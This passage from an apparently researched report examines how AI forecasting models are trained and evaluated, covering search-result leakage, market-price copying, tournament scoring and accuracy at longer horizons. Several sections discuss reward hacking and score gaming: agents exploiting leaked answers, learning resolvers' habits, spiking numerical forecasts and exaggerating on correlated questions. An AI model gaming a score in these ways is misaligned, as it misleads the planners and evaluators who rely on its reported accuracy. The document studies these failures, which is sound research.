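To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages for 93 questions. With pages free of later information, its Brier score was 0.242, about the same as with no pages. With pages that contained major clues or the answer, it was 0.108. All 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller. *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, found leaks with every search provider it tested. With date-filtered results from two of these providers, Gemini scored 0.137 and 0.080, far better than any model or the market did with live evidence.

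Training on such leaks teaches the agent the wrong search habits. If one of four rollouts finds an updated page and correctly forecasts 0.99, the training step reinforces its search queries as well as its forecast. The agent can learn to look for trackers and timelines, and to treat an event's absence from a timeline as proof that it did not happen. For a live question, the timeline ends today and contains no direct information about next month. Ye and colleagues prove that their reward for agents favours honest forecasts, but only if the evidence and the agent's notes contain no information about the outcome beyond what is in the dated news archive.

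*Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a training setup that never fetches prediction-market sites, removes results and lines of text dated after the cutoff, and has Claude Haiku check each remaining result for indirect clues to the answer. These steps may still miss bias in the search engine's ranking. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology was prominent, probably because the ranking reflected what became relevant about Wuhan after the pandemic began. Filters on individual pages can't detect this bias because each page is old.

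Saving the evidence before the outcome is known avoids these problems. Bosse and colleagues had agents research their questions in October 2025 and saved the results, so that models could forecast from them months later. However, a model trained on saved evidence can practise weighing it but cannot try new searches. Using earlier cutoffs to get longer horizons makes leaks worse. In El Lahib and colleagues' test, about 46% of the pages Google returned for 2021 and 2022 cutoffs contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025, because pages have had more time to change since the earlier cutoffs.

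### Copying the crowd's forecast

An agent that finds a market price can copy it and score well without any judgement. Paleka and colleagues point out that many benchmark questions have had public forecasts for years. People on Manifold had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving models the market price and measuring how much the models improve on it.

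In a similar comparison, *ForecastGym* found that Gemini disagreed with the market about half as much when it could see the market price. Its Brier score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the market's, so it would have done better by copying the price.

The shortcut is most direct when the market price is also the training target, as it was for Levy. In a note added in October 2026, Levy reports that 8 of the 1,024 news summaries contained the target price or a figure near it. Because the penalty for each question was capped, the four of these in the condition with less information could change the gap between any two models by at most 0.039. The trained models led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 0.2 to 0.3, so copying explains little of that lead.

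Copying the market price is reasonable for someone who only wants the best available forecast, but it gives a model no practice on questions without an active market, which include most decade-scale ones. Traders also bet on how the market will settle, which can differ from what happens. A trader who expected the wrong ruling on the Ukrainian mineral deal would have been right to buy yes, so a model trained on prices can learn expectations about the resolver as well as the event. Xu and colleagues describe training on prices instead of outcomes as accepting more bias in return for less variance, because prices are less noisy but can reflect thin trading and herding.

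### Whether trained forecasters exploit unclear rules

No published study appears to show a trained forecaster exploiting ambiguous resolution criteria. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that the flaws they found inflated the reported results of language-model forecasters. The concern is based on the mechanism and on related behaviour in other tasks.

The closest evidence comes from Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026). In *Avalon-M1*, they trained teams of agents on 147 kinds of tasks and audited them for reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task. The hacks they list include leaked reference answers and solutions that agents could recover from the task environment. These are shortcuts to a known answer and do not involve ambiguous criteria.

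Outcome rewards would do little to discourage such habits. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, checked 150 forecasts on 30 live Polymarket questions for errors such as overstated evidence and unsupported changes in probability. Forecasts with these errors picked the correct outcome about as often as those without them.

The reward for predicting a resolver's mistakes is limited, however. If the resolver flips a share e of answers, a model that knew which ones would improve its expected Brier score by e(1 − e)(1 − 2q)², where q is the event's probability. With 3% flipped, the improvement is 0.029 for events that are almost certain to happen or not to happen, but only 0.005 for events with a 30% chance. In Turtel and colleagues' comparison, training with the Brier score improved the model's score by 0.021 overall. A real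 model could predict only some of the mistakes, so on typical questions learning the base rate would improve its score much more. The incentive to predict the resolver is larger where the criteria are vague and the resolver's interpretation decides the answer.

A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same questions with different rulings on the borderline cases. If their forecasts on new borderline questions differed in the same direction as the rulings, the copies would have learned their resolvers' habits.

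### What excluding ambiguous questions removes

Developers mostly deal with ambiguity by removing ambiguous questions. Turtel and colleagues exclude questions they cannot resolve unambiguously, and Bosse and colleagues keep only those with the top clarity rating. This makes the reward more reliable and leaves less room for exploiting unclear rules. But checking the wording alone cannot catch every case. Wen and colleagues asked models to predict from a market's rules whether it would end in a dispute, and the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that disputes arise mainly from how events unfold, such as conflicting reports or slow official confirmation.

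Removing questions after the event catches more of these cases, but it also removes partial outcomes from the training data. Suppose 20% of questions about whether two governments will sign a treaty end in a clear yes, 65% in a clear no, and 15% in something between, such as a joint declaration with a few binding clauses. If the developer discards the unclear cases, yes is the answer to 20 of every 85 remaining questions, and the model learns to give it a probability of about 24%. Its forecasts assign no probability to a partial agreement, which may be the outcome a government most needs to prepare for.

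Many strategic questions are vague, such as whether a country will remain a democracy or whether AI will be under effective international control by 2040. Before anyone can forecast these, someone has to decide what would count as an answer. AlphaBet's training prompts supply the exact criteria, source and date, so the model gets no practice at deciding this. A planner can write the criteria instead, but must then choose measurable events, such as a signed treaty or an election held on time. Those events may not settle the original question, since a country can hold its elections on time while ceasing to be a democracy.

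## What forecasting-bot tournaments reward and what they show

Forecasting tournaments score finished systems, usually called bots, on questions that are still open when the bots answer. The bots can't have memorized the outcomes, so a good result is stronger evidence of skill than the same result in backtesting. Tournaments also shape later bots, because developers copy the models, tools and prompts of the entries that did well.

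### The main contests

Metaculus runs the best-known series, FutureEval. Its main bot tournament runs three times a year, each time with 300 to 500 questions and $50,000 in prizes, according to Metaculus (2026). In spring 2026 a new question opened every two hours and closed 90 minutes later. Typical questions in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March.

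MiniBench is a faster version, with a new $1,000 contest of about 60 questions every two weeks. Software writes and resolves the questions. In the Metaculus Cup, bots compete with human volunteers but can't win prizes. Metaculus (2026) reports that one of its own bots, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, finished 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Cup. But most participants answer only some of the questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of them, the bot also ranked 33rd, below the middle.

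The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which issues rounds of 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The other half, called dataset questions, are generated by applying templates to databases. An example is whether a company's share price will be higher on a given date than it is now. *The Copier Line*, an analysis by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), explains that bots give one forecast for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question. A new entry appears on a preliminary leaderboard after about ten days, ranked on dataset questions alone, and joins the main leaderboard after 50 days.

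### Peer scores

Metaculus ranks bots by peer scores, which measure how well a forecaster did compared with everyone else on the same question. To compare a forecaster with another, Metaculus divides the probability the forecaster gave to what happened by the probability the other gave, then multiplies the natural logarithm of the result by 100. The forecaster's peer score is the average of these comparisons with all the others.

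Suppose three bots forecast 50%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. The 80% bot scores 100 × ln(0.8/0.5) = 47.0 against the 50% bot and 100 × ln(0.8/0.6) = 28.8 against the 60% bot, so its peer score is the average, 37.9. The 60% bot gets −5.3 and the 50% bot gets −32.6. The three scores always add to zero. A bot can't change its rivals' forecasts, so its expected peer score is highest when it reports the probability it believes, just as with the log score.

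Metaculus ranks bots by their total peer score across all questions. Ranking by average score would give forecasters a reason to skip difficult questions, as Sempere and Lawsen (2021) show in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 can expect to worsen it by answering any question with a true probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. Ranking by total score removes this problem but rewards copying the crowd. Sempere and Lawsen prove that, under a relative Brier score, submitting the crowd's average forecast is never worse than leaving a question blank, even for someone who knows nothing about it.

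### What tournaments select

Most leading entrants use general-purpose models with no training specific to forecasting. Paleka and colleagues noted in 2025 that this was true of the best language-model forecasters, and later tournaments fit this pattern. In a survey after the autumn 2025 season, 34 of 39 bot-makers said they used a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable then available. In spring 2026, the ten best-placed outside bot-makers who answered the survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts. Seven of the top ten bot-makers were hobbyists.

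There are a few possible exceptions. Mantic's bot came fourth in spring 2026, but Metaculus cautions that Mantic's tournament entries may not have used its fine-tuned model. Foresight-32B, trained with the *Future-as-Label* method, reached first place on a live leaderboard for sports forecasts. Torchcast, whose entries led ForecastBench's preliminary board in July 2026, combines models it trained itself with commercial ones.

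Tournaments therefore mainly select models, tools and prompts. The model mattered most at first. Metaculus enters dozens of simple bots that share a prompt of about 30 lines and differ mainly in the model they use. The best of them came second out of 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025, 14th out of 134 that autumn and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. As other developers adopted frontier models too, scaffolding began to matter more. Scaffolding is the software around the model, including repeated searches and methods for combining several forecasts. In autumn 2025 the top five bots with scaffolding beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 peer points per question. Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding helps a bot about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

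This process can also spread habits that suit short questions. Metaculus's shared prompt tells the model that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for a tournament where most yes/no questions resolve no, as 80% did in the second quarter of 2025 and 67% did in spring 2026. The tournament results don't show how much weight the status quo should get in ten-year forecasts.

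Some bot-makers also cap their forecasts, for example at 5% and 95%. In the autumn 2025 survey, 38% of prize winners did this, and the winners who did tended to score higher. If a bot would otherwise answer 99%, lowering that to 95% loses 4 peer points when the event happens and gains 161 when it doesn't, which is more than eight times the spring winner's average gain per question. The cap therefore raises the bot's average score if more than about 2.5% of its 99% forecasts turn out wrong, which can easily happen if it sometimes misreads a question. But a cap, like wrongly recorded answers, hides the difference between a 1 in 100 risk and a 1 in 10,000 risk.

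Tournaments also supply test questions for developers such as Mantic that do train models. A season has only a few hundred questions, so tournaments are more useful for testing a trained forecaster than for training one. About half the participants Metaculus surveyed found MiniBench valuable for improving their bots, because it gives feedback within weeks.

Feedback from the crowd's forecasts seems to be less useful. Metaculus used an automated method to find a prompt that brought GPT-4.1's forecasts closer to the community's. On live questions in autumn 2025, the optimized prompt averaged 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the original.

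### Betting everything on one event

A strictly proper score doesn't guarantee honesty from a forecaster who wants to come first. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. One forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance, another believes it has a 90% chance, and the one with the better score wins a prize. If both are honest, the first forecaster wins only when the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, so by her own estimate her chance of winning rises to 80%.

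The problem is worse when many questions depend on the same event. Suppose a contest has ten questions about policies that one candidate would introduce and the other would not, and each candidate has a 50% chance of winning. An honest bot answers 50% to all ten and gets a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. A bot that answers 100% to all ten scores 0 if that candidate wins and 1 otherwise. Its expected score is 0.5, twice as bad, but it beats every honest rival half the time.

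The table compares this with contests in which each question depends on a separate coin-flip event.

| Forecast on every question | Expected Brier score | Chance of beating honest bots: ten questions, one shared event | Ten independent questions | A hundred independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 0.25 | – | – | – |
| 60% | 0.26 | 50% | 38% | 14% |
| 100% | 0.50 | 50% | 5% | almost 0% |

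When bots forecast the same event, one that exaggerates slightly beats honest rivals as often as one that exaggerates a lot. A larger exaggeration can help because other bots may be exaggerating too, and the most extreme forecast on the correct side wins. Adding questions reduces the advantage of gambling only if their outcomes are independent.

Suppose 90 bots in this contest are honest, five answer 60% and five answer 40%. The top five will always be one of the two biased groups, so the honest bots can never do better than sixth. Developers who copy the top five will copy a bias that happened to match the outcome. Paleka and colleagues call this a winner's curse, because the leader among many differently biased bots probably leads partly because of systematic overconfidence.

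They also show that the problem persists when forecasters exaggerate only moderately and the questions don't all resolve the same way. For example, a hidden fair coin flip might decide whether every question in a contest has a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of resolving yes. An honest forecaster who doesn't know the result says 50% and gets a log score of −0.69 per question. A forecaster who always says 2/3 averages −0.64 if the chance is 2/3 and −0.87 if it is 1/3. That is worse in expectation, but in a long contest a forecaster who guesses the flip correctly will almost certainly beat the honest one.

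Standard GRPO creates a similar contest during training, because dividing rewards by their spread favours the winning rollout however narrow its lead.

### Whether bots have done this

Some contestants have chosen their forecasts to improve their chances of placing well. Witkowski and colleagues describe the winner of a 2017 college basketball forecasting contest, who modelled his competitors' likely entries and searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who "tried to deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning".

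There seems to be no documented case of a language-model bot betting on a shared event in this way. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models do it, and point out that models often give inconsistent answers to related questions, which would undermine the strategy. The popularity of capping also suggests that successful bot-makers worry more about large losses than about missing first place. However, a bot can benefit from such a bet without intending to make it, because a model whose training text made it slightly too sure of an election result would lean the same way on every related question.

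However, bot-makers have exploited the scoring of numerical questions. Some questions with whole-number answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, initially accepted forecasts over a continuous range. Some bots put all their probability in narrow spikes at the whole numbers, which raised their scores even though they had no better idea of the answer. Metaculus calls this a "porcupine distribution" and now converts such questions to a format with separate whole-number options.

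Metaculus also reduces the reward for correlated bets by giving related questions lower weights. If ten questions that depend on one election each had a weight of 0.1, together they would count as one question. In spring 2026, the top ten bots were the same without the weights, except that the eighth and tenth swapped places, so correlated questions apparently had little effect on that leaderboard. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods, so that a lucky guess about one election helps in only one of them.

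Another solution, proposed by Witkowski and colleagues, is to award the prize by a lottery in which better scores improve a forecaster's chance of winning. They prove that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. With two forecasters, each one's chance is one half plus half of her score minus the other's, where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. In the earlier example, the forecaster who believes 80% would estimate her chance of winning at about 50.5% if she is honest and 49.4% if she says 95%. A version with a separate lottery for each question picks the best forecaster almost certainly when there are enough questions. But it guarantees honesty only if learning the answer to one question would not change anyone's forecast on another, which is untrue of questions that depend on the same election.

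### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus measures bots against its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their records on the site. A team of ten Pros answers a random sample of the bots' questions, and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picks ten bots using only the questions the Pros didn't answer, then compares the two teams' combined forecasts. A negative score means the bots did worse.

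| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

In the second quarter of 2025, 54 bot-makers competed on 348 questions, 93 of which allowed a comparison with the Pros. Metaculus found that every Pro beat every bot. A score of −20 means the bot team typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the Pros did.

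By spring 2026 this had risen to about 99%. There were 173 bots and 297 scored questions, 99 of them shared with the Pros. The remaining difference could easily be due to chance, but Metaculus cautions that this doesn't show the two teams were equally good. The Pros did better on 64% of the shared questions, but the bots' wins tended to be by larger margins. The bot team was slightly ahead on numerical questions and slightly behind on yes/no and multiple-choice ones, though these groups are small.

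Nine of the ten Pros also beat every bot individually. Much of the bots' improvement depended on combining them. The top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Including weaker bots made the combined forecast worse. The Pros had advantages, including three days for each question and the chance to read each other's forecasts and comments. The Pros' skill may also have changed between seasons, so the change in scores doesn't measure only the bots' progress.

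### The claim of parity on ForecastBench

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made a similar claim using a different test. The best system on the main leaderboard, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast (p = 0.41, meaning that a gap that large would often arise by chance between equally accurate forecasters). Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable, with p-values of about 0.15. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

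The Institute cautions that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from those the new systems answered, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. It also notes that the confidence intervals overlap so much that the results support parity better than an AI lead, and that early leads can disappear. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on the preliminary board in March 2026, but only one was by April. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the outcome. By July, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters on that board.

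ForecastBench also complicates the market questions by giving forecasters the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting this price unchanged. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and always answering 50% scores about 50.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
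| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Submitting the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

An entry can therefore get most of the score above 50 by copying the market. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each would appear to beat the market if it were the only entry tested. About half the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, so traders already considered many of the events nearly settled.

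Newer results should clarify some of this. The Institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, which would replace the two-year-old comparison. Metaculus opened its summer 2026 season on 18 May, but it appears that no comparison with the Pros had been published by early October.

### Which horizons the results cover

The spring 2026 season opened on 7 January and its questions resolved by the end of May, so no forecast was made more than five months ahead. Near-parity with the Pros was therefore shown only for events a few weeks or months away. The claim about ForecastBench covers a similar range for new systems. The Cassi entry that Dominus analysed is dated 10 May 2026, and the Institute published its claim on 16 July, so the claim apparently relied on outcomes that came within about ten weeks.

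The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, so their questions have had longer to resolve, but only 57 of the 90 market questions they answered had resolved two years later. The other 33, which probably include many of the slowest questions, don't yet count towards anyone's score. ForecastBench scores at different horizons give some evidence of how quickly accuracy declines, but they can't yet cover a decade.

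A ten-year tournament could test bots on long-range questions, but the bots would be long out of date by the time it ended. Metaculus's simple bot based on GPT-4o came fourth in the third quarter of 2024 and 82nd out of 96 less than a year later. Developers would replace any bot entered today many times before its ten-year forecasts resolved, and they would choose each replacement using questions that resolve within months.

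## How accuracy changes as questions reach further ahead

The bots that came close to professional forecasters did so on events a few weeks or months away. To judge how much to trust their ten-year forecasts, planners need to know how quickly accuracy falls as the deadline moves further off. Comparing average scores on short-range and long-range questions can give the wrong answer, even about whether accuracy rises or falls.

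### Why raw scores mislead

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, quote a ForecastBench question on whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh will still hold a particular world record on a given date. Suppose the record has a 20% chance of being broken each year and a forecaster knows this. The table gives the forecaster's expected Brier score for different deadlines.

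| Deadline | Chance that the record has fallen | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.4% | 0.004 |
| 1 year | 20% | 0.160 |
| 3 years | 49% | 0.250 |
| 5 years | 67% | 0.220 |
| 10 years | 89% | 0.096 |

The forecaster knows the same amount in every row, but the score gets worse up to about three years and then improves, because the outcome is nearly certain after a week, most uncertain after three years and fairly predictable again after ten. A raw score therefore has to be compared with the score that someone who knew only the base rate would get at the same horizon.

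Long-range questions also tend to cover different subjects. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous writer niplav suggests that the topics people like to forecast far ahead, such as population and climate, are easier to predict than markets and elections. Language models' accuracy depends on the subject too. According to *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025), news articles improved models' forecasts in some categories and worsened them in others, where the models gave too much weight to rumours or recent events.

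Early resolution causes a less obvious distortion. Suppose someone forecasts 20% on all 100 ten-year questions from the earlier example, each of which has a 20% chance of resolving yes. The 20 questions that resolve yes do so at various times during the ten years, and each scores 0.64. The 80 that resolve no all do so after ten years, and each scores 0.04. If a researcher plots the scores against the time each question took to resolve, forecasts seem to improve with distance, although every forecast was the same.

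Researchers can avoid most of these problems by holding the question fixed. They can compare early and late forecasts on the same question, or ask about the same event with several deadlines. The second method still needs a base-rate comparison, as the swimming record shows.

### Hobbyists on Metaculus and PredictionBook

niplav collected about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, a site where users record predictions and judge the outcomes themselves. The Metaculus figures are snapshots of the community's combined forecast, and the PredictionBook ones come from individuals. niplav then measured how the Brier score changed with the time left until resolution.

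| Comparison | Metaculus | PredictionBook |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts pooled | Slightly worse at longer range (correlation 0.02) | Slightly better at longer range (−0.02) |
| Whole questions compared with each other | No clear relation (−0.01) | Slightly better for longer questions (−0.05) |
| Forecasts on the same question | Worse at longer range | Worse at longer range |

Only the last row compares forecasts on the same question, and on both sites the earlier forecasts are less accurate. Pooling the questions hides this on PredictionBook because longer-running questions there were easier on average, an example of Simpson's paradox. Early resolution probably contributes as well, because niplav measured PredictionBook's ranges up to the day users actually judged the question.

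The data show that forecasts get less accurate as they reach further ahead, but not how quickly. niplav fitted a straight line to the scores on each question and averaged the lines. On Metaculus the average line rises by 0.003 a day, which would take the Brier score past 1, the worst possible, in about a year. niplav calls this result nonsensical. Curves that level off at 0.25 don't give a reliable estimate of when forecasts become nearly useless either. Two such curves, fitted to the same pooled Metaculus data, give 3.6 years and 75 days.

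One reason is that the data contain few long-range forecasts. The median range was about four months on both sites, and fewer than a quarter of the forecasts had ranges above a year. The longest range was just under four years on Metaculus and just over ten on PredictionBook. Metaculus only opened in 2015, so more of its long questions will have resolved since the data were collected, but niplav knew of no large collection of resolved forecasts with ranges above ten years.

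### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Measuring accuracy over longer horizons requires forecasts recorded decades ago. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, commissioned a 2018 study of long-range forecasts, but its results were hard to learn from. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists vague wording among the obstacles.

The most useful evidence comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Tetlock asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for the probability that particular states would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about states' borders changing and states losing territory to a secession. The last answers became known in 2022. Tetlock and colleagues counted forecasters as specialists if they had worked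 or published on the subject, and as generalists otherwise.

The design favours the forecasters because Tetlock and colleagues chose variables that change slowly and left out hopeless questions, such as who would be US president in 25 years. They also left out trivial questions, such as whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb. Over 25 years, 5 of the 42 nuclear questions and 9 of the 40 border questions resolved yes.

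Raw Brier scores got worse with distance in both areas. On the nuclear questions, the error grew by about 0.002 a year, or 0.04 between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts. But only one of the 42 nuclear questions had resolved yes after five years, compared with five after 25. Forecasting those base rates for every question would score 0.023 at five years and 0.105 at 25, a rise of 0.08, so the forecasters' lead over the base rate grew even as their raw scores got worse. The specialists beat the base rate by wide margins at 10 and 25 years, when there were more events to distinguish from non-events.

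AUC-ROC makes the comparison easier because its expected value does not depend on how many events happen. Tetlock and colleagues calculated it in a later commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024).

| Questions and forecasters | AUC-ROC, 5 years | AUC-ROC, 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, specialists and generalists | about 0.86 | about 0.75 |

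The specialists ranked nuclear candidates almost as well 25 years ahead as five years ahead. They gave India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three that later declared themselves nuclear powers, average 25-year probabilities of 71% to 75%, while generalists gave them 51% to 54%. On questions about borders, specialists had no advantage, and both groups got noticeably worse further ahead. Both groups' 25-year Brier scores were about 0.15, not far below the 0.174 from forecasting the base rate alone.

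Tetlock and colleagues take up the political scientist Daniel Treisman's suggestion that the difference lies in how regular the causes are. A state needs certain technology, money and motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can check for them. Borders change for many local reasons. If this is right, accuracy at a given horizon depends heavily on the subject, and no single rate of decline applies to all forecasts.

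The study also found that accuracy fell more slowly in the area where specialists already had an advantage at five years. This fits the idea that people who understand a subject well enough to forecast it at short range also do better further out. But the evidence comes from two subjects, and even the "short" forecasts reached five years, far beyond anything in the training sets for language models.

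Good short-range forecasters can also make mistakes when they extend a forecast to a longer period. If an event has a 20% chance in each five-year period and the periods are independent, its chance is 1 − 0.8² = 36% over ten years and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% over 25. Most forecasters who began with a five-year probability of 10% or more raised it by less than this formula implies for longer periods. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula.

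The sample is small. The 14 yes answers come from only 12 distinct changes, because forecasters judged Pakistan and North Korea in both years. Forecasters answered in steps of ten points, so 65% of answers were zero and the results can't show whether they could tell a 1% risk from a 4% one. Tetlock and colleagues attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

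A single event could also have changed the ranking. In 1997, nuclear specialists gave an average 11% chance to the use of a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and generalists gave 18%. The specialists scored better because it did not happen. If it had happened by 2007, their average Brier score on the 10-year and 25-year forecasts would have been 0.85, worse than the generalists' 0.73. For rare disasters, 25 years of outcomes is not enough to tell which group judged the risk better.

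### What ForecastBench can and can't show yet

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has the right design for measuring how accuracy changes with distance, in which each dataset question has eight deadlines: 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, and 1, 3, 5 and 10 years. For example, a bot might have to forecast for each date whether protests in Niger will have risen by at least 10%. The wording, data source and available information are the same each time.

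Scores split by horizon do not seem to be readily available, though the first rounds could in principle now support a comparison from one week to a year. The superforecasters' three-year forecasts from July 2024 can be scored in July 2027, their five-year forecasts in 2029 and their ten-year forecasts in 2034. The market questions are less useful for this comparison because each has a single closing date.

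The main ForecastBench ranking can't show how much accuracy falls as questions reach further ahead, either. To compare forecasters who answered different questions, Bastani and colleagues adjust each Brier score for the question's difficulty. For market questions, they measure difficulty by the market's own Brier score. For dataset questions, they use a statistical model to split each score into a part due to the forecaster and a part due to the question. If every forecaster does worse at three years than at a week, the model treats the three-year questions as harder, and the decline disappears from the adjusted scores. The method could still show that one forecaster loses more accuracy than the others on longer-range questions, which is what someone choosing between models needs to know.

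### Stock forecasts from one day to six months

The most detailed scores by horizon for a trained language model come from the stock market. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained two models, with 8 and 30 billion weights, to predict a share's return over 1, 2, 5, 10, 21, 42, 63 or 126 trading days. The models could look up prices, indicators and news dated up to the decision day. They learned first from example investigations, then by reinforcement learning on actual returns. The outcomes used in training ended in December 2023, and the 396 test forecasts run from May 2025 to June 2026.

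A forecast scores zero if it gets the direction wrong. If the direction is right, it scores up to 100, depending on how close the predicted size is to the actual one. A forecast of +3% for a share that rises 5% earns 75, and a forecast of +0.5% earns 18. Guo and colleagues call horizons of up to 10 trading days short and those from 21 to 126 trading days (about one to six months) long.

| Model | Short horizons (232 tasks) | Long horizons (164 tasks) |
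|---|---|---|
| Trained, 8 billion weights | 49.3 | 43.7 |
| Trained, 30 billion weights | 56.4 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.3, without this training | 48.9 | 57.4 |

Both trained models scored lower on long horizons than on short ones, by 5.6 and 4.1 points, but these drops are small relative to the noise expected with this many tasks. If scores vary by about 35 points from task to task, which is plausible for this measure, each drop has a standard error of about 3.6 points. The comparison with GLM-5.3, a larger general-purpose model, is more informative because all three models attempted the same tasks. The larger trained model scored 7.5 points higher than GLM-5.3 on short horizons and 5.1 points lower on long ones.

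This could mean that training helps mostly at short range, but Guo and colleagues report scores by horizon only after training, so we can't tell how much the two models gained at each range. Their overall scores rose from 24.0 to 47.0 and from 27.4 to 54.7. The models did not lack practice at longer range, since nearly half of the training tasks (1,832 of 3,807) had long horizons.

GLM-5.3 may also have known some of the answers, because its developer released it in August 2026, after the last test forecast date. It scored 28.1 on the final test period, from March to June 2026, and its overall average implies about 64 on the earlier periods. A simple rule that follows recent price trends scored about the same in every period. A model is more likely to have learned from its training text that a share rose sharply over half a year than that it rose 1% on a particular day, so any such knowledge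 would help most on long horizons.

The choice of tasks also inflates every model's score, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks where the evidence available at the time pointed towards what then happened. On all 412 candidates from the final period, the larger trained model's score fell from 54.2 to 35.2, and the smaller one's fell from 46.5 to 25.9, below the trend-following rule's 28.3. They do not break these scores down by horizon.

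Training raised the size of the typical forecast from 14% to 79% of the actual move for the smaller model, and from 18% to 86% for the larger one. The scoring rule is partly responsible for this increase, though Guo and colleagues regard the small forecasts before training as a weakness. The rule rewards forecasting a move of typical size, even when the evidence about its direction is weak. Suppose a share has a 55% chance of rising 5% and a 45% chance of falling 5%. A model that forecasts the expected return of +0.5% scores 10 points on average, while one that forecasts +5% scores 55.

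The models learned more than to make every forecast bigger. Multiplying the untrained smaller model's forecasts by the best single factor raised its score from 24.0 to 31.6, and using a separate factor for each horizon raised it to 34.2, still well short of the trained model's 47.0. The gain from separate factors suggests that part of the skill is estimating how far shares usually move in a given time. The study doesn't test whether a model can do this for a horizon it wasn't trained on.

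Statistical time series show more clearly how a lead can shrink as forecasts reach further ahead, because the same forecasts can be scored over different distances. *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (2026) compares general-purpose language models with specialized forecasting models on 249 stretches of data, predicting 12 steps ahead. The researchers improved the language models' written instructions without changing any weights, then scored the forecasts over the first 3 steps, the first 6 and all 12. The best language model with improved instructions had an error 33% lower than the best specialized model over 3 steps, but only 14% lower over 12. Claude Opus 4.6 without those instructions beat the specialized models over 3 steps and lost to them over 12. Its forecasts usually started at a sensible level and then followed a trend that the data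 didn't support.

### Has anyone tested transfer to longer horizons?

No study seems to have trained a language model on one range of horizons and tested it on a longer one. The stock models that Guo and colleagues tested had been trained on all eight test horizons. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) compares fine-tuned models' predictions of Polymarket price changes over 5 minutes, 1 hour and 24 hours, but the training data included all three horizons. In AlphaBet, the median forecast was 8 days ahead in training and 6 days ahead in the main test.

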